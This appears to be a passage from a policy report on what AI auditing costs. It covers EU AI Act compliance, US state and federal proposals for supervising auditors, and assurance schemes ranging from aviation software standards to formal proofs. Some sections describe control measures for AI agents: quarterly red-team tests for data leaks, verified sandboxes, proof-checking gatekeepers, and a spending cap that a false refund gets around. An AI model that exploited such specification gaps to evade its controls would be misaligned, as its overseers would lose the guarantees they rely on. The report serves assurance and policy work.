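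Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the quality management system separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company to set it up from nothing and €71,400 a year to maintain.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) used the study to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also warned that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, about what the study's most expensive quality management system would cost to set up and run for a year.

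Three researchers from the study team objected to this use of their work. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) pointed out that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that meet none of the requirements yet. The Commission had estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

Much of the disagreement comes from two assumptions, and the study's figures show how much each matters. The first concerns whether the quality management system is a new cost.

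| Company | Quality system already in place | New quality system |
|---|---|---|
| One high-risk system | €29,277 | €222,277 to €359,277 |
| Twenty high-risk systems, cost of each | €29,277 | €38,927 to €45,777 |

A new quality system multiplies the cost by about 8 to 12 for a company with one AI system, and raises it by between a third and a little over half for a company with twenty. These figures exclude yearly maintenance and any fees for an outside assessor.

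The other assumption is the share of systems that count as high-risk. Suppose European companies develop 10,000 AI systems in a year. If 5% are high-risk and every developer already has a quality system, the total cost is about €15 million. If 15% (1,500 systems) are high-risk, it is about €44 million. If those 1,500 systems each come from a different company, and each company has to build a quality system at the low end of the study's cost range, the total is about €333 million. A critic and a supporter of the Act can therefore use the same study and reach totals that differ more than twentyfold.

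Both sides have a point about the quality system, because the added cost depends on what the company already has. A maker of medical devices already needs a quality system, and the 2026 amendments confirm that it can fold the AI requirements into that system. Attributing the full €193,000 to the AI Act would be misleading for such a company. A start-up that sells only hiring software may have nothing comparable, so most of the cost would be new. The Act lets the start-up use internal control instead of an outside assessor, but it would still need a quality system.

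The share of systems that count as high-risk is also uncertain. Jacobs and colleagues note that a system with a listed use can escape the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or doesn't materially influence a decision. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only assists the user or improves efficiency doesn't count, even inside a regulated product. Both exceptions lower the total cost, though a company may need legal advice to find out whether it qualifies.

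### What has changed since 2021

The Commission's verification estimate now looks low for companies that need a notified body. BSI's minimum of three days on the technical documentation costs €13,068, compared with the estimate's €7,500, and the application fee and quality-system assessment are extra. The estimate could still be reasonable as an average for all high-risk systems, because most of the listed uses don't require an outside assessor.

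The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the 2026 amendments that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities have made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they don't estimate the added cost. Standards should reduce the cost when they arrive, because without them a company has to work out what a requirement such as "robustness" means and then persuade an assessor that its interpretation is right.

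Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, an article on a trade news site, attributes to the Commission a higher estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That is more than two and a half times the 2021 estimate, whose two parts add up to between €9,000 and €14,500. But the new figure is second-hand and may include different costs or apply to a different group of systems, so it is safer to treat it as a sign that expected costs have risen than as a replacement for the 2021 estimate.

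### Commercial certificates

Companies can also buy certificates that no law requires but that customers ask for when they choose a supplier. Two examples are certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard from the first section, and for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company. The two involve quite different work.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system and normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. AIUC-1 covers the AI agent itself as well as the company's policies. Under the version that the AI Underwriting Company launched in 2025, a certificate lasts one year and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months, including attempts to make it leak data or produce harmful output.

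| Assessment | What the assessor examines | How often |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management system | Full audit every three years, surveillance every year |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's controls on it | Yearly certificate, technical tests every quarter |
| Notified body under the AI Act | The quality system and one product's documentation, sometimes with its data and model | Before sale, after substantial modifications, and regular surveillance of the quality system |
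| AAL-1 audit | One frontier system and the decisions about it | Once, over a few weeks or months |

Assessors usually quote a price for each client because the work depends on the company's size and the number of products and sites, but a rough estimate is possible. BSI plans to charge €2,390 a day for its AI Act work. If ISO/IEC 42001 audits cost the same per day, and a company with 50 AI systems needed 20 days of them over three years, it would pay €47,800, or less than €1,000 per system. The cost per system is low because the assessor looks at only a sample of what the company does.

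Quarterly testing costs more but catches changes sooner. If each round used the 299 runs from the previous section, at $14 a run, model fees would be about $17,000 a year. The company would also pay the people who design the attacks, read the results and audit its policies.

A company may be able to use one certificate to reduce the cost of another. BSI lists an existing accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one factor in how long its AI Act assessment takes, though the certificate wouldn't replace that assessment. If it shortened the quality-system work in the sample bill from five days to three, the company would save €4,780, which is too small to be a good reason to get the certificate.

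### Why small firms pay more per system

Large companies can spread some costs over many products. Suppose a large company has ten face-recognition products at one site. It pays one application fee and one annual fee, and BSI needs ten days to assess the quality system and six for each product's documentation. The total would be €294,515 without any discount, or about €29,500 per product. That is 27% less than the €40,240 a small firm with one product would pay for the assessment in the sample bill, even after its 15% discount.

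The difference is much larger relative to revenue. The table combines BSI's fees and the 2021 estimates from Renda and colleagues with invented revenues. It assumes that the small firm has to build a quality system, at the lowest cost Renda and colleagues estimate, while the large company already has one.

| | Small firm, one product | Large company, ten products |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | €2.5 million | €500 million |
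| Assessor's fees | €40,240 | €294,515 |
| Preparing the products | €29,277 | €292,770 |
| New quality system | €193,000 | none |
| **Total** | **€262,517** | **€587,285** |
| Share of one year's revenue | 10.5% | 0.12% |

The discount saves the small firm about €7,100, less than 3% of its total cost. A larger discount from the assessor wouldn't help much either, because the firm would still spend almost 9% of a year's revenue even if BSI charged nothing.

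A simpler quality system would save the company much more. The AI Act originally allowed only microenterprises to meet some of the quality-system requirements in a simplified way, and the 2026 amendments extend this to all small and medium-sized enterprises. If the simplified version cost half as much, the firm in the table would save €96,500, more than twice the assessor's fee. The Commission still has to write the guidelines on which parts companies can simplify, so nobody can calculate the real saving yet.

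The simplified rules exclude small firms that have "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under the EU's definitions, this generally means that another company owns at least a quarter of the firm or controls it. A ten-person start-up could therefore need the full quality system because a larger company bought a quarter of it.

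## What does it cost governments to set up and supervise AI auditing?

The cost to a government depends mostly on what work it takes on. California officials expected a public register of AI auditors to cost $5 million to $10 million, and a commission that regulates frontier companies to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A draft federal law would authorise $100 million a year for an agency that would license auditors and also test models itself. All of these figures come from plans rather than actual spending, and legislators later changed or dropped several of those plans.

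### Keeping a register of auditors

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an online register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must supply information that includes their certifications, standard procedures and the laws they audit under. The agency publishes this information, takes complaints from the public, and can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

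In April 2025 the agency expected initial costs of $5 million to $10 million for software, data processing and staff, and thought that fees might cover the running costs. By August the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gave the same range as an annual cost, which would total $25 million to $50 million over five years. The annual figure may mix start-up and recurring costs, since the estimate depends on both according to the committee's analysis. The analysis lists the main expenses as building and running the register, handling complaints and managing the fund, but gives no number of staff and no amount for any item.

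The legislature's analyses repeated the annual figure in August 2026, even though the bill had changed a lot. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state law required. The final version defines covered audits more broadly, lets the agency investigate violations, and starts two years later. Investigations take staff time, so the register could cost more to run than the agency expected in 2025.

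The agency can charge auditors an annual fee, up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. It has not set the fee yet, but the amount will depend heavily on how many auditors register. If the register cost $5 million a year and fees covered all of it, each auditor would pay $10,000 if 500 registered, or $250,000 if only 20 did. The higher fee is between 42% and 83% of the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit.

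The lower number is more realistic at first. A 2025 legislative analysis named just three firms as examples of existing AI auditors, and another in late August 2026 noted that California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. The state will therefore probably have to pay much of the early cost or charge fees that small auditors can't afford.

Customers also learn less from registration than they would from accreditation. According to the 2025 analysis, the scheme did not include any evaluation or endorsement of the auditors. The final law adds stricter rules on independence and record-keeping, but the agency still mainly collects information and doesn't have to test whether an auditor is competent. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, has to investigate complaints about them. The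 board had warned in 2025 that overlapping responsibilities could add to the cost.

### Deciding which auditors are expert enough

A second California law, SB 813, creates a category called independent verification organization (IVO) for auditors that have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency has to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency also has to convene working groups and report their findings to the legislature. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO.

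Anthropic supported both laws. It said that AB 1405 audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, while IVOs have the expertise to assess advanced models directly.

The July version of SB 813, two months before the bill passed, was much more expensive. It created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for advanced safety. The Assembly Appropriations Committee couldn't calculate the ongoing cost but thought it would probably total tens of millions of dollars. The state would have had to build a website where outsiders could submit their own standards, and contract with AI experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards. It would also have needed staff to run the commission, take the standards through the state's rule-making process and keep them up to date.

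The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. In response, the committee suggested adding staff or giving the detailed work to separate groups. The state's technology department worried that the commission would duplicate work already under way on California's 2025 frontier AI law.

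Legislators removed the commission in August, and the Assembly's analysis of the final bill gives the cost as "Unknown". The Senate's analysis of the same bill still includes the old estimate of tens of millions, but the real cost should be much lower because most of the expensive items were for the commission. The agency will still need some expert staff or advisers to tell competent assessors of frontier models from incompetent ones.

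An earlier version could also have increased court costs. Courts would have presumed that developers of certified AI had taken reasonable care unless an injured person rebutted this. According to the Senate's fiscal analysis, this could have led to more complex cases, and each eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff time.

### Regulating the developers as well

Both California laws are about auditors, but a proposed ballot measure would have had the state regulate frontier companies directly, through a new California AI Safety Commission with seven members, an executive director and staff. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's finance director estimated in a January letter that this would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

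The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of supervising auditors alone, because certifying independent evaluators was only one of the commission's jobs. It would also have registered companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm, issued yearly certifications, carried out investigations and issued emergency orders. In limited circumstances, it could have delayed an expansion of an AI system's abilities. The estimate covers the pay of commissioners, staff and technical experts but gives no headcount, and the analysts cautioned that they did not know how many companies the commission would regulate.

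Companies would have paid for the commission through registration fees based on their California revenue and yearly charges of up to 0.5% of that revenue (or, in some cases, charges based on their research spending in the state). At the full 0.5%, raising $30 million a year would require regulating companies with a combined $6 billion in California revenue. If the first registration fees didn't cover the cost of setting up the commission, the state could have lent it up to $10 million, to be repaid with interest.

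Charging the industry still leaves taxpayers with some risk. The analysts said companies might change their research or investment in California in response, which could affect the state's tax revenue, but they didn't predict whether this would happen.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315 puts nearly all the cost on developers. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, examines its internal controls and explains any important departures. The company must publish a summary, and the state's attorney general and emergency-management agency can see the report. If six companies each bought a $500,000 audit (both numbers are invented), they would spend $3 million a year, while Illinois would pay only to read the six reports and act on them.

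The Illinois law costs the state little, partly because the state has few duties under it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that it doesn't give any state agency explicit power to write rules for the audits. Auditors must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but he thinks these requirements are too vague to guarantee a working system. The California legislative analyses support him, since they found no industry consensus on how to conduct an AI audit. Illinois saves the cost of writing standards, but its auditors may have to decide what the law means.

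Virginia has spent even less so far. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study whether the state should license IVOs and to recommend legislation. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Governments can face much higher costs as users of AI than as supervisors of auditors. Another California bill, AB 1018, would set rules for automated systems that affect people's housing, jobs, health care and other important matters. StateScoop reported a legislative estimate that state and local agencies could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year complying with it, partly on audits. A government would have these compliance costs even if another authority did all the supervising.

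### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, would license and oversee AI auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). CAISI would move out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't regulate companies. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO to audit them twice a year, and CAISI could order more audits at any time.

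Bullock reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a spending law, and CAISI would have to hire people and sign contracts before spending it. The money would have to pay for CAISI's own evaluations of American and foreign AI systems as well as auditing. The draft's audit requirements would expire after three years, so full funding over that period would total $300 million for all of CAISI's work.

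For three years, the draft would also block states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. That could override the Illinois audits, so part of the federal spending might replace state supervision rather than add to it.

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the licensed auditors, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would supervise them, so we can't simply use the $100 million for CAISI as the cost of this bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also divides developers by size, based on both revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

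| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks only whether a company does what it promised, and doesn't need a federal licence. The IVO has the harder task of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough.

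The government's work would be much harder than keeping a register. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would also have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, review every developer's report of a serious safety incident, and settle disputes over redactions in published assessments, usually within 30 days. Five very large developers would produce at least ten IVO reports a year, plus yearly audits and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

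Some of the work would be urgent. If an IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model. Suspending a safe model or failing to suspend a dangerous one could be very expensive, so the Commerce Department would need people who could judge the evidence quickly.

Under the bill, large developers would pay a registration fee, but only enough to fund the register of developers. Licensing auditors and reading their reports would need other funding.

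The bill also includes provisions in case auditors are scarce. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one with room for new clients, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs. Like any federal bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

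Bullock argues that the federal government should start building this capacity early, because expertise takes more than a few months to develop and an emergency might not allow that much time. He also thinks federal agencies are far better equipped than states to write and enforce complex rules. That is plausible, but it depends on Congress funding the staff and the Commerce Department prioritizing the work, which Bullock doubts.

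### The White House accord

While Congress considers these bills, the White House is relying on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

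These dates are awkward because the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The hiring deadline also doesn't settle how much the auditor will see, so one company could buy an AAL-1 audit and another a much deeper one, and both would meet the deadline. The arrangement should cost the government little at first, since the companies do the hiring, but someone will have to pay for expert staff if the government wants to check the auditors' work.

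### What the money would buy

The official estimates don't give staff numbers, but these can be roughly estimated from the cost of specialists in the same field. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operating expenses. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including the organisation's other expenses. The table compares this rate with the invented $300,000 used earlier for METR's team.

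| Yearly budget | Staff at $300,000 each | Staff at AVERI's planned rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (low estimate for California's register) | 17 | 11 |
| $10 million (high estimate for the register) | 33 | 22 |
| $30 million (one possible reading of "tens of millions") | 100 | 65 |
| $100 million (authorisation in the federal draft) | 333 | 215 |

These numbers are only a rough guide to scale, because a state agency may pay less than AVERI and much of the register's early budget would go to software. At either rate, $100 million a year would pay for a substantial federal agency. The low estimate for the register would pay for a team about two or three times the size of METR's six-person group at Anthropic.

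A government that tests models itself, as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI do, may also have to pay for the runs. Testing one claim with 299 three-hour runs of GPT-6 Astra costs about $119,000, as estimated earlier. At that price, testing 20 claims about each of five models would cost about $11.9 million in model fees, more than the high estimate for California's register. A government that only supervises auditors avoids most of this cost, because the auditors run the tests and the government reads their reports.

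But a supervisor that never repeats a test has to take the auditor's results on trust. The FRONTIER Act would let the government check some results without building its own laboratory. The Under Secretary could require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, and the developer would presumably pay for it.

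## How fast does the cost rise with the certainty required?

A supervisor or customer can demand stronger evidence than an ordinary audit provides, and older industries give some idea of the cost. In IT security, an evaluation at the fourth of seven levels costs roughly four times as much as one at the second. In aviation, certifying the most critical software can cost about twice the usual amount. Mathematical proof has cost far more, roughly $670 per line of code in the best-known example, though AI is now doing more of that work. No one has yet proved that a large AI model is safe.

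### Aviation software

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as a way to get airborne software approved. The developer first works out what would happen if the software failed. This sets the software's level, from A (failure could destroy the aircraft) to E (failure would not affect safety). Ansys, an engineering-software company, explains in its guide *What is DO-178C* that each level has its own objectives, and that the developer must meet some of them "with independence", which means that someone other than the author must check the work.

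| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | The high-level requirements |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test that sets off the alarm may be enough. Level B requires at least one more test, in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, the developer has to show that height, wheels and flaps can each change the result on their own, which takes at least four tests, compared with eight to try every combination.

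Public cost figures come mostly from companies that sell help with certification. Synopsys, which sells code-checking tools, puts the typical cost at $25 to $100 per line. It says auditors' scrutiny of the most critical code can double that. Developers typically write one test procedure for every two to four requirements, so one project with about 1,300 requirements would have needed 325 to 650 procedures. People also had to write and review the project's design documents.

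Some steps up in level cost more than others. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by the consultancy AFuzion, says cost and time rise with each level because documentation, design, reviews and testing all become more rigorous. But it also argues that level B costs little more than level C in practice. Developers already have to test detailed requirements at level C, and those tests usually exercise 80% to 90% or more of the branches in the code, so level B adds tests only for the rest.

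These increases are small compared with the increase in reliability that regulators want. Regulators tolerate a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, which is 10,000 times rarer. An assessor who relied on failure-free test runs would need about 10,000 times as many to demonstrate the lower rate. Yet level A, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, has only nine more objectives than level C, which applies when the failure would be major.

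Complying with DO-178C is cheaper than testing because nobody has to measure the failure rate. The developer supplies evidence of careful work, and the regulator assumes that careful work makes failures rare enough. The standard doesn't state the argument for this assumption, so a NASA project reconstructed it in a report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. An AI certificate based on the same approach could require much more care at a moderate cost, but it wouldn't establish how likely the system is to fail.

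### IT security

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), officially defined by ISO, describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as its documentation describes. The laboratory sees more of the design at each higher level, including source code at EAL4, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design.

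The available prices come from several countries and years, so they show only roughly how fast the cost rises. Interviewees in a PwC study attached to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2017) estimated the cost of an EAL1 certificate for a video-surveillance system in Italy. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, gives prices for EAL2 and EAL4 without citing a source. BAUER GROUP's *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)* gives one manufacturer's planning figures for EAL3 and EAL4.

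| Level | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | About €20,000 | About 6 months | European Commission |
| EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months | UT Austin |
| EAL3 to EAL4 | €70,000 to €265,000 | 12 to 24 months | BAUER GROUP |
| EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years | UT Austin |

EAL4 costs between 3 and 4.4 times as much as EAL2, comparing low prices and high prices separately. The two sources disagree about EAL4, perhaps because the manufacturer had simpler products in mind. Other interviewees in the PwC study estimated that a Common Criteria certificate costs €500,000 and takes more than a year, but they didn't specify a level.

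Paperwork accounts for much of the time an evaluation takes. Laboratory officials told the US Government Accountability Office that companies needed about six months on average to write the documents before testing could start (*Information Assurance*, 2006). Companies that kept their documents up to date could get later evaluations faster and more cheaply. Slow evaluations also made certificates less useful. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the approved list didn't have the latest versions.

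American officials told GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly every product, and that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But a company could drop a flawed feature from the scope of the evaluation and still get its certificate. GAO found that those running the scheme had never measured its effectiveness, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with the companies. Buyers therefore had no good evidence on whether products with expensive certificates had fewer break-ins than products with cheap ones.

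The American scheme has since moved towards a fixed set of requirements for each type of product, called a protection profile. In a brochure, NIAP (2023), which runs the scheme, promises companies more predictability, greater speed and lower cost. The EU still grades certificates, but at only two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. Assessors have been able to issue these certificates since February 2025 (ENISA, *EUCC*).

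Duplicate certificates can raise the price as much as a higher level does. The PwC study found that a maker of alarm systems typically needed 10 to 15 certificates to sell throughout the EU, which cost €200,000 to €300,000 in total. Companies expected a single certificate accepted everywhere to cost €40,000 to €60,000. Most of the extra €160,000 or more went to repeating checks rather than increasing certainty.

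### What a proof involves

Even EAL4 relies on tests and on people reading the design. Formal verification replaces some of that with mathematical proof. It requires a specification of what the system must do, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that the model meets the specification.

Suppose an AI agent can make payments, and a small program has to limit its spending. The specification is that approved payments never total more than $1,000 in a day. In the model, the program takes one request at a time, adds the amount to the running total, and approves the payment only if the new total is $1,000 or less.

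The total starts the day at zero, which is within the limit. If it is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program either refuses the payment or has checked that the new total is within the limit. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests. A tester could try a million sequences of payments and miss the one that breaks the program, but the proof covers every sequence. Engineers write such proofs in a computer-readable language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

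The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the real server handles two $400 requests at once when the total spent is $600. Each request looks acceptable on its own, so the server approves both, and the agent spends $1,400 in total. The proof is still valid, but only for a server that handles one request at a time.

### seL4

The best-known large proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built it. The group proved that 7,500 lines of the C code behave as the specification requires. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code.

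The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is $5 million, or about $670 per verified line. The Synopsys figures for aviation come to between $25 and $200 per line, so seL4 cost roughly 3 to 27 times as much. But the 25 person-years included a lot of new research and tools that later projects can reuse. If that was half the effort, a similar kernel would cost about $330 per line.

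The seL4 team's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) claimed that the team's methods already cost much less than traditional ways of building highly reliable software, but two to three times as much as ordinary development. Because people had written almost all of the proof by hand, the post suggested cutting costs by reducing the lines of proof per line of code and by generating proofs automatically.

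The proof leaves several things to trust:

- The 1,200 lines of start-up code and the assembly code have to be right.
- The processor has to behave as the model describes.
- Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.
- An attacker may still be able to learn secrets by timing how long operations take.

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, are another weak point, because a faulty one can add a bug to correct code. The seL4 team later extended its proofs to the translated code on some processors. Verifying CompCert, a C compiler, took other researchers about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

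Tests of verified software suggest that proofs make it more reliable in practice. The seL4 project's page on its proofs cites a study in which researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make the verified compiler CompCert mistranslate programs. CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such errors. ARIA cites an American military programme in which systems strengthened with formal methods withstood intense attacks by testers. One of them controlled a helicopter that could carry a crew.

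### What researchers can prove about AI

A neural network is a mathematical function, so in principle people can prove things about it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that many of these networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of speed and distance.

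Each network had 300 units that either pass on a signal or output zero, so there were 2^300 possible patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The software could rule out large groups of patterns at once, but the work can still grow extremely quickly with the size of the network. Later tools can handle larger networks, but mostly for narrow claims, such as that tiny changes to an image won't change its label.

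Large language models are much harder to verify because they have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows how to write "never helps with a cyberattack" as a mathematical condition on the words a model produces. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around the model, such as the payment program or an agent's sandbox. A proof that the sandbox works holds however the model inside behaves. The cybersecurity targets ARIA has in mind include the software that runs AI models.

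Researchers can sometimes avoid a direct proof of safety for a network that controls physical equipment by using a certificate in the mathematical sense, which is a function whose properties guarantee safety. For a ball in a bowl, the function could be its energy. If the energy always falls until the ball reaches the bottom, the ball will settle there, and nobody needs to calculate every path it could take. A similar function might show that an AI controller keeps a power grid stable. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of that name, warns that a direct proof may not be feasible for such a controller. It explains that an AI system can instead search for a certificate and a small trusted program can check it, which takes far less work than finding it.

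### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks a proof before the system acts. The guarantee can be a probability. In a made-up example, an AI system that balances a power grid might have to prove that each plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout. A "gatekeeper" would block any plan without a valid proof.

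Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats accurately enough, or measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For instance, predicting whether a new molecule will harm people would require modeling a great deal of human biology. Buyers would also have to inspect a physical machine closely and repeatedly to know that it still matched its proof.

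Supporters accept that the guarantee depends on the model, as Ammann wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their own uncertainty. Engineers who don't know the exact strength of a beam can design a bridge for the weakest beam they might have received. Similarly, the grid controller would have to prove its plan safe for a range of possible demand. Ammann's 2026 plan adds monitoring during use to detect when observations no longer fit the model.

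These replies work best where engineers already have good models. Their drawback is that a wider range of possibilities makes it harder to prove that any plan is safe. If demand could be 10% above the forecast instead of 2%, the grid operator has to keep more spare power stations running. For a general-purpose chatbot, the model would have to predict what millions of people will do with the chatbot's answers. Dickson's objection looks decisive for such chatbots for now, because nobody can say how wide the range should be.

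### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government is funding the largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, through ARIA. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will finish at the end of 2027. Ammann now directs it and Dalrymple is its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

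The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. AI also improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for proofs.

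In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified cybersecurity software. It planned to fund three to six teams with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, plus a separate team of attackers with £2 million to £3 million. The work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the attackers have one week to try to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and all end by November 2027.

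Security software suits this approach because digital systems have fewer unknowns than the physical world. But ARIA excludes attacks that rely on tricking people, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical signals from the hardware. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

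### Cheaper proofs

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a mistake does little harm. The proof checker rejects a wrong proof, however convincing it looks, and the AI system can try again. When an AI grader wrongly approves a transcript, it gives no sign of the error.

The 2026 call cites a 2025 test in which AI models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies programs in Rust) and 27% in Lean. If every task took a person the same time, an 82% success rate would leave people with 18% of the work, cutting the cost of their labour by a factor of more than five. The actual saving would be smaller, because the tasks the models failed are probably the hard ones. The test tasks were also separate, whereas the parts of a kernel depend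 on one another. But the models tested are now more than a year old.

ARIA's budgets show what it expected proofs to cost in 2026. A typical team has two to four people and can spend up to about £200,000 on computing in each cycle. Over 15 months, that is 2.5 to 5 person-years of work and up to about £1.6 million of computing, roughly half of a £3 million grant. If such a team verified something as complex as seL4, it would have replaced at least 20 person-years of work with computing. The programme is testing whether teams can do this, so the budgets are not evidence of a saving.

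Cheaper proofs would be particularly valuable for products that change often. A change to verified code can break its proof, and repairing the proof by hand may cost more than making the change. If AI systems could repair proofs overnight, developers could keep a certificate current through monthly releases.

### The cost of the right specification

A proof checker can't verify that the specification expresses what people wanted. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain every item from the input, exactly once.

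The payment program has a subtler gap. Suppose refunds count as negative payments. The agent pays a fraudster $1,000, records a false refund of $1,000, and pays the fraudster again. The approved payments never total more than $1,000, so the program meets its specification while the owner loses $2,000. Someone who knows how payment fraud works would probably notice this, but an engineer who knows only how to write proofs might not.

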